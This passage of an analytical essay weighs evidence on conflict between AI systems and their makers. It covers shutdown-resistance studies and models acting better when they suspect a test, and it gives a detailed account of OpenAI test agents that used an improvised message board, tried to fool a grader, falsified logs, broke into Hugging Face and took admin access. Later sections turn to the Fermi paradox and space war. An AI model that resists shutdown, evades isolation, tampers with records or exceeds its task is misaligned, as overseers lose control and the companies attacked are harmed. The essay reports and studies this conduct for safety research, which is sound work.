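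The same year, Palisade Research reported that some models interfered with attempts to shut them down during a task, sometimes despite an explicit instruction to allow it. Instrumental convergence predicts this behaviour. Researchers at Google DeepMind suggested instead that it came from ambiguity over which of two instructions took priority. When they made the priority clear, the resistance they had been studying disappeared.

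Their result makes a drive to survive a less likely explanation, at least for the models they examined. The behaviour could still do harm, because people in real workplaces often write ambiguous instructions, and an AI system that misreads them might disable its off-switch. But a fault that clearer wording removes is very different from the behaviour of the patient agent in Saklakov's model, which would resist however clear its instructions were.

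Models may also realise they are being tested. Anthropic found that Claude misbehaved less often when it said it thought the scenario was a test than when it said it thought the scenario was real. If models behave better when they suspect a test, experiments will underestimate the danger. Experiments could also overestimate it, because a model given a contrived story with an obvious opportunity for blackmail may supply the expected ending. Asking the model what it believes doesn't resolve the problem, because its stated beliefs may not drive its choices. Records of how deployed agents behave can help, though they lack the controls of a laboratory experiment.

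### How far a game is from a civilisation

Models sometimes repeat history instead of responding to the situation. In Napoleonic war games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. A model that threatens nuclear war in a simulated Cold War may also be repeating history. A successor machine civilisation would face situations with no precedent in human writing, and there is no good way yet to tell which of a model's behaviours would persist in them.

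The models in these games also had nothing of their own at stake. The experimenter supplied the country, the enemy and usually the aim. The forecast is about systems that own things, remember past dealings over many years and pursue goals that nobody assigned to them. War games between language models are better evidence about a nearer danger, in which human governments take military advice from AI or let it carry out their policies, as they do with the drone fleets in Critch and Tsimerman's story. Those governments would supply the country, the enemy and the aim, much as the experimenters did in the games.

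The bargaining theory would be fairly easy to test with current models. Two models could exchange offers on how to divide a prize, knowing that fighting over it would destroy part of it, before either could attack. The experimenter could vary how much a war would destroy, how quickly one side was growing stronger, and whether promises were binding. If the models fought mainly when the theory predicts that no deal would hold, there would be some reason to apply it to machines. If they fought even when a binding deal would have left both better off, the theory would be missing at least one cause of war between machines.

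## What deployed AI agents have done

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task over many steps. Nobody had given these agents an enemy or told them to attack a company, so the incident avoids the main weakness of the war games. It is good evidence on whether agents will act together against human instructions, but much weaker evidence on whether agents from different developers would oppose each other, because all of these came from one developer.

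Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One was OpenAI's own technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

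### How isolated agents found each other

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software using one particular flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they shared a service for installing software. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used this service to leave a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the service as a message board.

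Many of them were probably right that their tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. By this report's calculation, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Only a small minority of the agents took part, at most 6% if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000.

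Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of the tasks. But they believed that a grader would read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the permitted flaw, so hundreds of them began looking for ways to fool it. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and many of the recipients delegated parts of theirs to other agents. On 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds stopped their work to join the attack. About 700 agents took part in total, gaining control of parts of the company's systems and downloading private code.

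OpenAI had not set up the grader the agents feared, or any other check on how they got their answers, so they could have passed by submitting the ones they already had.

The agents had instructions to use only the assigned flaw. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. One decided to continue anyway, reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it."

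### What they wanted from Hugging Face

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system look for motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found several in most of them, but the researchers did not have time to check the results carefully.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the grader or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
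| Gain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

Understanding the grader was the main motive for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30. OpenAI gives more weight to the second motive, saying the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. On either account the agents wanted to pass a test, and power over people isn't among the reasons given, so the difference hardly matters for a forecast of conflict. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

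The third row is more worrying. Although these agents were working on many different tasks, two thirds of them wanted infrastructure or login details that could be useful for many purposes, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. The formal models require patient agents, but each of these had a limited budget and would stop running within days.

The agents' deception was also aimed mostly at the grader. At least a fifth of those studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% managed to falsify small parts of it, in what looked like tests. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people, though some attached harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious changes they submitted to Hugging Face. Falsifying records to deceive the grader can also mislead people, because they rely on the same records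 to find out what an agent has done.

### The agents that did not join

About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, but few of them are known to have refused. Of 533 agents already active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined, so at most about 50 held back. Many of the other non-participants may have stopped running before the attack began. Wijk and colleagues did not analyse the non-participants as a group, so the number who stayed out on principle is unknown.

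They did find one clear refusal, by an agent that came across the attack, concluded that it was malicious and decided to keep away. Another went on using stolen login details but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked for consent on the board. Another agent vetoed the email as manipulation of a real person, and the third agent dropped the idea. Judging by its name on the board, the agent that objected had originally found the stolen login details.

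These agents could recognise an ethical limit and sometimes kept to it, but they set those limits erratically. None of them warned a human, and the agent that refused did nothing to slow down the other 700. A search of all the records found only three to six agents that considered warning a human. Some thought that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. An easy way to report might have changed this, though nobody has tested that on these agents.

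### Loyalty or a shared problem?

Some agents helped the others by volunteering for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, or that might crash the computer they were running on. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little of their budget left and sometimes pressured them heavily. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run for an experiment, then agreed after others urged it to, reasoning that its own prospects were "already near zero".

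This is some evidence against the claim that capable agents will try to survive, since an agent with a strong drive to keep running would not have volunteered. But most of the volunteers had little to lose, because they were either about to stop anyway or thought the grader would fail them whatever they did.

Training is a more ordinary explanation for this behaviour, although the behaviour also looks like evidence for a machine faction whose members put the group first. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Agents had been leaving each other notes through the same software service since May, during training, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. In one training run, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply. This resembles the breeding problem that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry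 described, in which people select for a trait without noticing it.

The agents also lost little by cooperating. OpenAI graded each agent on its own task, so an agent that passed took nothing away from the others, and a trick that fooled the grader would have helped them all. The incident therefore doesn't show what copies of a model would do if they were competing for something scarce. If only the ten best agents could pass, those with a useful discovery would have a reason to keep it to themselves.

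Even with little to fight over, the agents got in each other's way. One had asked others to leave its work alone, found it changed, and blamed someone "reckless or malign". Another proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. The agents had quickly set up part of what machine factions would need to bargain. But a signature proves only who made a promise, not whether they will keep it, which is the harder problem in the theory of factions.

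### Agents of different origin

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of OpenAI's publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol. Both groups used the same board. On 19 July, agents running a third OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems. They did not need an alliance with the earlier agents to benefit from their work.

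So a difference between models was not enough to create opposing sides. But all three models came from one company and probably shared much of their training. Agents from competing developers might cooperate just as readily if they had the same problem to solve, or they might obstruct each other if their owners' interests clashed.

Other companies' agents have shown habits like those seen in OpenAI's models in July. Wijk and colleagues note that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving these agents, and they cite an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on unsanctioned behaviour during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Breaches like these show agents going beyond what their testers intended, but they are not evidence of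 agents taking sides against one another.

The closest thing to a clash between different developers' models came after the attack, when Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a model from Beijing-based Z.ai, to reconstruct what had happened from about 17,600 logged events, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. GLM 5.2 was helping to undo the work of OpenAI's models, but people at Hugging Face had chosen it and given it the task. If AI systems do end up on opposing sides, it may start this way, with their owners deciding whom to oppose.

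### From cheating to seeking power

A war between machines and their makers would require agents that can act together and have a reason to fight. The July incident is strong evidence that agents can act together. Hundreds of them divided up work, appointed coordinators and carried out an attack within three days of finding each other, using a channel that nobody had built for them. Goldstein, by contrast, imagined AI systems learning to cooperate in stages, through strikes and pooled money.

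There is much less evidence that the agents had a lasting reason to fight. Agents that wanted power for its own sake, or for some long-term goal, should try to keep it when their task no longer requires it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all eleven of the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Activity then declined. When Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day, one decided to wait for access to return and another told the board that its login details no longer worked. Wijk and colleagues describe no attempt at retaliation.

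The events inside OpenAI are harder to interpret. Its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and by 19 July agents had gained extensive control over some of the company's research computers. OpenAI regards all of this as a by-product of the agents trying to solve the test. That may be right, but the independent investigators examined only events up to 13 July. The third model's discovery shows that one group of agents can leave behind access that a later group can use, so a series of short-lived agents might build up control that none of them planned to have.

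Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs before the breach that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board, but advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. It then shut down the test and locked the research model away. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers and had no means of resisting, so they were far from having the roughly equal power that Goldstein's argument requires.

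Their behaviour also seems to depend heavily on how people set them up. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. Changing the setup should have less effect on an agent with a fixed goal of gaining power, unless the agent was waiting for a better chance. OpenAI was testing its own models, so an outside group would need to repeat the experiments to confirm the result.

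The independent investigation had its own weakness, because copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the analysis. Wijk and colleagues used them because they had six days for about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words long. The copies often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch them lying but couldn't rule it out. If AI systems did tend to protect each other, an investigation like this would probably underestimate that tendency.

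The investigators' agreement with OpenAI also excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, the question that matters most for forecasting conflict. The Decoder reports that METR wants future inquiries to cover this, along with whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. Experimenters could study the first question directly by letting agents gain control of a system to finish a task, then asking them to give it back afterwards. Agents whose only goal was to pass a test would have no reason to refuse.

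## What the silence of the sky can show

All the AI systems in the experiments and incidents so far depended on people. If another civilisation has ever built machines that didn't, the outcome might be visible from Earth. Astronomers have looked for signs of other civilisations for about sixty years and found none. Some researchers think this is a clue to what superintelligence does to its makers.

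### The Fermi paradox and the Great Filter

In 1950, over lunch at Los Alamos, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the huge number of places where civilisations could arise and the lack of any trace of one. Distance doesn't resolve it, because a probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light would cross the galaxy in about 10 million years, and the galaxy is roughly 10 billion years old. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) estimates that getting a 10-kilogram probe to that speed takes about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a large power station produces in half a day.

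In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson gave the name "Great Filter" to whatever stops nearly all matter in the universe from giving rise to a lasting, visible civilisation. The filter may lie in our past, for instance if life hardly ever begins, or in our future, if civilisations like ours nearly always fail. *The Great Filter* (Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra, 2026) describes Hanson's original scheme as having eleven requirements: a suitable star and planet, nine difficult biological steps, and a civilisation that doesn't destroy itself. If each has a 1% chance, the probability that a given star produces an expanding civilisation is 10⁻²². The observable universe has about 10²² stars, so we could easily be the only one. Self-destruction is one of the eleven factors in this illustration, and war with machines would be only one form of it.

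### Garrett's argument

The astronomer Michael Garrett thinks the filter is ASI and lies in our future. Progress in AI depends mostly on data and computing power, whereas space travel is limited by energy, materials and the human body. Garrett therefore expects any civilisation to build an ASI while it still lives on one planet, where a single disaster can end it. Rival states might hand their weapons to AI systems that escalate a conflict into nuclear war, or an ASI might find its makers a nuisance and release a virus. He thinks technical civilisations typically last only 100 to 200 years.

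He then puts this lifetime into the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy that are sending out radio signals at any one time:

N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_t × L

R* is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the share of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of suitable planets each of those stars has. The next three factors are the share of suitable planets where life begins, the share of those where intelligence evolves, and the share of those where it develops advanced technology. L is the number of years a civilisation transmits. Astronomers have measured the first three factors fairly well, and Garrett takes their product and the product of the next three to be 0.1 each. This gives N ≈ 0.01L, so if civilisations transmit for 100 to 200 years, the galaxy has one or two of them, including ours.

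The second 0.1 is a guess. Garrett calls it optimistic and notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. If only one suitable planet in a million ever produces a technical civilisation, N is L divided by 10 million. The expected number of civilisations in the galaxy would then be 0.1 even if each lasted a million years, which would explain the silence without AI or any other danger.

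The optimistic value also creates a problem for Garrett. If N ≈ 0.01L, a new civilisation appears somewhere in the galaxy every hundred years, or about 50 million over the past five billion years. For an even chance that none of them ever spread, each could have had no more than about a 1 in 70 million chance of escaping the filter. (This is the present author's arithmetic.) It is hard to believe that any danger is so reliable, especially one that depends on how, and how carefully, each species builds its machines.

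Garrett's remedy is also doubtful. He hopes that settling other planets would let part of a species survive an AI disaster, but a reader of Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) replied that superintelligent machines could reach a space colony before the settlers did. Wilman and colleagues add that nuclear war, a pandemic or climate change could produce the same short lifetimes without ASI.

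### Machines that won would be easier to see

An ASI that killed its makers would outlive them. It could build probes, and it would cope with long voyages better than any animal. We see no such machines, and none has wiped us out. Lewis (2015), in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, first posted in 2012, therefore argued that the silence counts against hostile AI as the main filter. The same objection appears in Centauri Dreams, and *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) reports the more general argument that once a civilisation has released self-replicating probes, its death can no longer explain why we see nothing.

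Garrett accepts that machines could spread through the galaxy, and he takes the absence of any civilisation spanning many stars as further support for a filter. But the filter must then stop the machines as well as their makers, and he allows for this by saying that a nuclear war could destroy both. This is most plausible while machines still depend on people, since self-sufficient machines might survive a war that destroyed their makers. The silence is therefore some evidence against the boldest version of the forecast, in which a successor machine civilisation wins its war and expands.

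Both sides could also disappear without fighting. *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) suggests that intelligent species learn to control their reproduction and then dwindle, while machines take over their work. The machines remain tools and stop when nobody is left to use them. Dougan concludes that machines will never become conscious, because otherwise we would see them colonising the universe. That doesn't follow, because a probe could copy itself without being conscious, as bacteria presumably do.

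### Machines that stay quiet

Perhaps the machines survive but do nothing we could notice. The astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggested in 2024 that machines need not be aggressive or expansionist, since natural selection did not shape them. A superintelligence that rewrote its own goal and became inert, as Menezes predicts, would also go unnoticed. The astronomer Sergei Popov, as summarised by Ivliev, thinks that rational AI would refuse to build a galactic empire if the only reasons were prestige and romance.

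The geologist Craig Walton replies to Rees and Livio in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*. He finds it contrived that a machine aggressive enough to kill its makers would then lose all interest in expanding. He also doubts that machines could escape natural selection. Copies in distant star systems would take years to exchange updates and would have to adapt to local materials, so they would diverge, and the ones that spread would become the most common. This argument applies only to machines that have already begun to expand, so it can't show that they would begin. The first is stronger, but an ASI might kill its makers only because they could switch it off, and then be content with one planet.

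The historian of astronomy Steven J. Dick argued in 2003 that we may live in a "postbiological universe". He reasoned that a civilisation able to improve its own intelligence will probably do so, and that many civilisations could be millions or billions of years older than ours, so most of them may have become machines by now. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) reaches a similar result by simulation, with artificial intelligence coming to dominate the Milky Way in most runs. The paper suggests that such an intelligence would see an unrelated biological species as neither a threat nor a resource, and so would ignore it or study it. That might explain why nobody has contacted us. But a galaxy full of machines should still give off waste heat and contain abandoned equipment, even if the machines have no interest in us.

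Ivliev thinks machine civilisations could leave very little for us to see. He accepts Popov's point about prestige but argues that a rational civilisation would still want backups of itself around other stars, and that small probes which hibernate and rarely transmit would be enough. A survey of about 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight, but such a search would not detect a few cold machines in the asteroid belt. He still concludes that old civilisations with self-sustaining industry in space probably never arose near enough to reach us, because otherwise their probes ought to be here. He also says that searches for such objects remain underdeveloped, so the evidence for this conclusion is thin so far.

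All these explanations need nearly every civilisation to behave the same way. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord make this objection in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) and point out that if 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves, the remaining 1% would still leave most of the puzzle unsolved.

### Life may simply be rare

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" argues that there was never much of a paradox. Suppose the chance of a civilisation at each star is the product of nine factors, and we know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2. Using the middle value of 0.1 for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means about 100 civilisations and practically no chance of an empty sky. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few very small factors are enough to make the product tiny.

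The real uncertainties are much larger. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that scientific knowledge leaves the rate at which life begins uncertain by at least 200 orders of magnitude. Including that uncertainty, they find a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy, before taking the silence into account. They then calculate how different kinds of silence should change the estimates.

| What we suppose astronomers know | Chance we are alone in the galaxy | Share of suitable planets with life (median) | Lifetime of a civilisation (median) |
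|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 52% | 0.64 | 1 million years |
| No civilisation at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 0.09 | 860,000 years |
| No civilisation within about 60 light years | 57% | 0.000003 | 450,000 years |
| No civilisation spanning a whole galaxy | 66% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 900,000 years |
| No settlers have ever reached us | 99.6% | 3 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1 million years |

The silence sharply lowers the estimated share of planets with life but barely changes the estimated lifetime of civilisations, because surprising evidence most affects the factor we knew least about, here the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence about whether we will soon go extinct. It seems to support Garrett's short lifetime only if the biological factors are fixed at optimistic values, so that only the lifetime can change.

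"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" says its result could change if the uncertainty about the early steps towards intelligent life were less than about seven orders of magnitude. If biologists showed that life begins easily and usually leads to intelligence, the silence would point to a later obstacle, and Garrett's argument would become much stronger.

### Expanding civilisations that have not arrived

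Machines may have conquered much of the universe without our being able to see it yet. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, model civilisations that expand quickly, last a long time, and visibly change the space they occupy. They want to explain why humans seem to have appeared so early. If life has to pass several very unlikely steps, most civilisations should appear long after today, on planets around longer-lived stars. They propose that expanding civilisations will eventually fill the universe, and that a species like ours can appear only in regions they haven't reached.

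We wouldn't see an expanding civilisation coming if it travelled fast enough. Suppose one starts a billion light years away and expands at 90% of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, its light reaches us after a billion years and its leading edge after about 1.11 billion, so anyone here would have only about 110 million years to see it before it arrived. At half the speed of light, they would have a billion years. Hanson and colleagues estimate that such civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, and that we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

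If the model is right, the silence of our own neighbourhood doesn't rule out machine victories farther away. But the model doesn't cover what the expanding civilisations are or how they treated their makers. It also provides no evidence about war between civilisations, because in the model two civilisations stop expanding where they meet.

Something like a late filter reappears in their figures. If expanding civilisations grow out of quiet ones that last about a million years, we should expect even one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if the chance of a quiet one becoming expansive is below about 1 in 10,000. War with machines might stop the rest from expanding, but so might a lack of interest in space. The whole model also relies on those very unlikely early steps, which *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024)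 disputes.

### Deadly probes

The most violent explanation for the silence comes from the astronomer and novelist David Brin, who discussed it in 1983. In his scenario, self-replicating probes, released deliberately or by accident, hide throughout the galaxy and destroy young civilisations before they can spread. A war that machines won long ago on one planet could then explain silence everywhere. The next section discusses one possible motive for building such probes, which is to strike first out of fear. Wilman and colleagues report the astronomer Milan Ćirković's view that the scenario fits all the evidence and has had remarkably little attention.

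Earth's survival is evidence against the idea that machine probes attack every living planet. Oxygen has been building up in our atmosphere for about 2.4 billion years, and a distant observer could take it as a sign of life, so such probes would have had plenty of time to attack. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be here to notice if Earth had been destroyed, but it is still hard to explain why the probes would have missed us for so long.

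Probes that wait for technology are harder to exclude. Suppose they respond to radio signals, which humans have been sending for a little over a century, and travel at a tenth of the speed of light. A probe nine light years away would detect our signals after nine years and need another 90 to arrive. Our survival so far then rules out only probes within about nine light years. If probes had filled the galaxy, one should already be in the solar system, so our survival counts most strongly against that version of the scenario. But that probe might be waiting for something later than radio, such as the first ASI.

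### War, peace or nobody at all

A simple use of Bayes' rule shows that the silence can do little to settle the forecast. The rule multiplies the initial probability of each explanation by the chance of silence if that explanation is true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The table starts with five explanations at 20% each. The chances of silence are invented, but any reasonable choice gives a similar pattern.

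| What happened elsewhere in the galaxy | Chance of silence | Probability after seeing silence |
|---|---|---|
| No other civilisation ever arose | 1.00 | 34% |
| Machines and makers destroyed each other | 0.99 | 33% |
| Machines survived but stayed quiet | 0.95 | 32% |
| Machines destroyed their makers and spread visibly | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| Machines and makers spread visibly in peace | 0.01 | 0.3% |

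The silence of the sky nearly rules out visible expansion, and equally so whether the expansion followed a war or a peaceful settlement. It barely helps distinguish a galaxy where every civilisation died fighting its machines from one that never had any civilisations. Someone who considered those two equally likely before taking the silence into account should still do so afterwards, to within half a percentage point. A war between machine factions that left no survivors would fit the silence just as well.

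The 0.99 assumes that almost no civilisations escape. If there had been 1,000 civilisations, each with a 1% chance of surviving and spreading visibly, the chance of silence would be about 0.00004, and the silence would favour an empty galaxy by more than 20,000 to 1. A theory of universal war therefore does worse against the empty-galaxy theory as the number of civilisations it assumes increases.

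Other discoveries could be more useful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written that he hopes Mars is sterile, because finding life that began there independently would suggest that life starts easily and would make a filter in our future more likely. Wilman and colleagues think that signs of ASI on worlds without signs of life might also point to a late filter, and to the danger of building such machines. But even finding working machines on a planet with no living makers wouldn't show that there had been a war, since the makers might have died out as Dougan describes and left the machines running.

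## Whether civilisations could profit from war across space

Nobody has observed an interstellar war, so predictions rest on physics and guesses about motives. A civilisation might attack a neighbour to gain resources, or only because it feared being attacked itself. Physics limits how often either kind of attack could succeed and determines the resources it would require.

### Striking first in the dark forest

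The best-known argument for war comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), which compares civilisations to armed hunters in a forest at night. Every civilisation wants to survive, and civilisations keep growing while the supply of matter does not. None can tell whether a distant civilisation is peaceful, or whether that civilisation believes its neighbour is peaceful, and exchanging messages could take centuries. Technology can also advance in leaps, so a neighbour that looks primitive today might be stronger by the time a weapon reaches it. A civilisation that accepts these premises will hide, and will destroy any other it finds.

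The argument combines two causes of war in the bargaining model, private information and a shift in power. It also suggests why a civilisation might build the deadly probes in Brin's scenario.

Its strength depends on how well a first strike works. Suppose a civilisation values its own survival at 1. It thinks a neighbour will destroy it with probability h if left alone, and that a first strike would succeed with probability s. If a failed strike means certain destruction, waiting is worth 1 − h and striking is worth s, so it should strike only if

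h > 1 − s.

If a strike is 99% reliable, a civilisation needs to see only a little over a 1% chance that its neighbour would destroy it to justify attacking. If the strike works one time in ten, that chance must be more than 90%. Possible witnesses also raise the threshold. If a successful attack carries a 5% chance that another hidden civilisation notices and destroys the attacker, the 1% threshold rises to about 6%.

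Gwern's *Colder War* lists four conditions that made a first strike so compelling early in the Cold War. An attacker could strike on all fronts at once, each blow was devastating, no defence could stop it, and the victim wouldn't see it coming in time to retaliate. A civilisation confined to one planet could be exposed in all four ways, but one spread over many moving habitats is much harder to hit everywhere at once, and the survivors could retaliate.

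### Enemies of our own making

Torres (2018), writing in Nautilus, assumes that no other species can settle the universe and argues that human settlers would still become each other's enemies. Populations on different worlds would evolve apart, and would change their own bodies and brains much faster than natural selection could. Their languages, religions and politics would also diverge, until some populations doubted whether others were conscious. Torres expects a security dilemma, in which each side's defences look to the other like preparations for an attack, so both arm themselves even if both want peace.

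The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought people needed a government strong enough to keep order, but Torres argues that distance rules out such a government in space. A call for help from a planet 20 light years away takes 20 years to reach Earth, and a police ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would need another 80 years to arrive. Deterrence would be unreliable too, because among billions of civilisations a victim might not know whom to punish. Torres adds that defences have often lagged behind new weapons, and that even a short period of vulnerability could be fatal.

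Torres drew on *Dark Skies*, a then-unpublished book by the political scientist Daniel Deudney. Deudney expects independent worlds to be highly prone to total war, with Earth at many disadvantages. Settlers would need to move asteroids, and they could use the same skill to drop them on a planet, with far more destructive power than all nuclear weapons together. He would give up large-scale settlement in favour of arms control.

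John Danaher replies in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) that isolation should make war less likely. In Hobbes's account, people fight because they compete for the same scarce things and can see who might take them. Colonies 200 light years apart would share no resources and seldom talk. Danaher adds that Torres's argument, read strictly, shows only that nobody could rule out a war, not that one is likely. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018), Ćirković calls the Hobbesian picture largely flawed and worries more that fear of war will delay settlement.

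Danaher's point works best for colonies that are content with what they have. If they keep growing, they will eventually want the same stars.

Others accept the danger but think institutions could reduce it. Crawford, in *Brightening the Skies*, proposes federal government between planets, starting with a stronger United Nations or a world space agency. This seems feasible within a solar system, where messages take minutes or hours, but not between stars. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes superintelligent surveillance aboard every probe, which would remove the hundred-year wait for police that Torres describes. But it would cover only probes launched after everyone had accepted the arrangement, and every faction would have to trust the surveillance system.

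### What an attack on another galaxy would take

Torres assumes that attackers will often have the advantage. The AI researcher Beren Millidge concludes the opposite about very advanced civilisations in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025). Millidge imagines a war between two machine civilisations, one in the Milky Way and the other 2.5 million light years away in Andromeda. Each uses all the energy of its galaxy and has no useful technology left to invent.

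Their fastest weapon would be a laser, since its victims get no warning before the beam arrives. Millidge supposes that many stars' worth of lasers could deliver 10^35 watts to an area a few hundred kilometres across. It would take about 10^32 joules to tear the Earth apart, which this beam would supply in about a millisecond. (He gives 10 microseconds, which is a slip.)

Focusing the beam is much harder than he suggests. Light from an aperture of width D spreads as it travels, so at a distance L it covers a spot with a radius of about

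r = 1.22 λL / D,

where λ is the wavelength. For a one-micrometre laser with a one-kilometre aperture, the spot at 2.5 million light years has a radius of about 190 astronomical units (AU), or 190 times the distance from the Earth to the sun. Even if the laser used the sun's entire output, its light would be about 9,000 times weaker there than ordinary sunlight on Earth.

To focus on a spot 300 kilometres in radius, the lasers would need an aperture about 96 million kilometres (0.64 AU) wide, not the thousands of kilometres Millidge mentions. The swarm of solar collectors he imagines around each star could be that large, so the weapon isn't impossible. But if the lasers were scattered thinly across that width, most of their power would miss the spot.

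Aiming is a bigger problem. Attackers in Andromeda see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could still hit stars and planets, whose orbits are predictable. But a habitat that changed its speed by one metre per second soon after the light they see left it would be about 1,000 AU from its expected position when the beam arrived.

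A projectile can correct its aim on the way. One kilogram moving at 90% of the speed of light (0.9c) has a kinetic energy of

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 2.29.

This comes to about 1.2 × 10^17 joules, or roughly 28 megatons of TNT, so the projectile needs no warhead. But because it travels more slowly than light, defenders who saw the launch would have about 278,000 years to prepare. They could blind its sensors and push it slightly off course instead of destroying it, and it would then almost certainly fly through the galaxy without hitting anything.

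Millidge thinks invasion ships would be useful only late in a war, because they have to slow down when they arrive. Carrying fuel for braking means they take more energy to launch, and their exhaust would point towards the defenders, who could see it for thousands of years. A ship could brake with a magnetic sail instead, but the drag would also give off radiation. Any ships that got through would face an enemy with all its industry nearby.

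In Millidge's plan, a prepared defender would take its stars apart for fuel and spread out over billions of habitats on irregular orbits. It would hide industrial reserves, place sensors far outside the galaxy, and keep enough weapons to strike back. He compares attacking such a civilisation to "trying to punch holes in a fog". The war would last millions of years and probably use up more resources than it gained, so even an ASI whose only goal was to make paperclips would make more of them by staying at home. For example, if the attacker had a 10% chance of winning and 30% of the conquered galaxy's resources would survive the fighting (both numbers are invented), the expected gain would be 3% of the galaxy's resources. The attack would not be worthwhile if it used more than that.

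Rob Wiblin went through this analysis in a 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast and contrasted the result with the dark forest. The condition for striking first supports him, because if a first strike on a scattered civilisation almost never succeeds, fear justifies one only when the attacker is nearly certain that the other side would otherwise destroy it. Millidge allows for exceptions, such as an attacker driven by hatred or a young civilisation that hasn't yet scattered.

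Scattering would also slow a civilisation's thinking in peacetime, because parts of a mind that exchange signals quickly have to be close together. Rivals that trusted each other could all concentrate, but each would then be an easier target.

### How far the defender's advantage reaches

The defender's advantage shrinks as the two sides get closer. The table shows how old the attackers' information would be when a beam arrived, how far a target could have moved in that time by changing its speed by one metre per second, and how much warning defenders would have if they saw a projectile launch.

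| Distance | Age of information | Target's shift | Warning at 0.9c | Warning at 0.99c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
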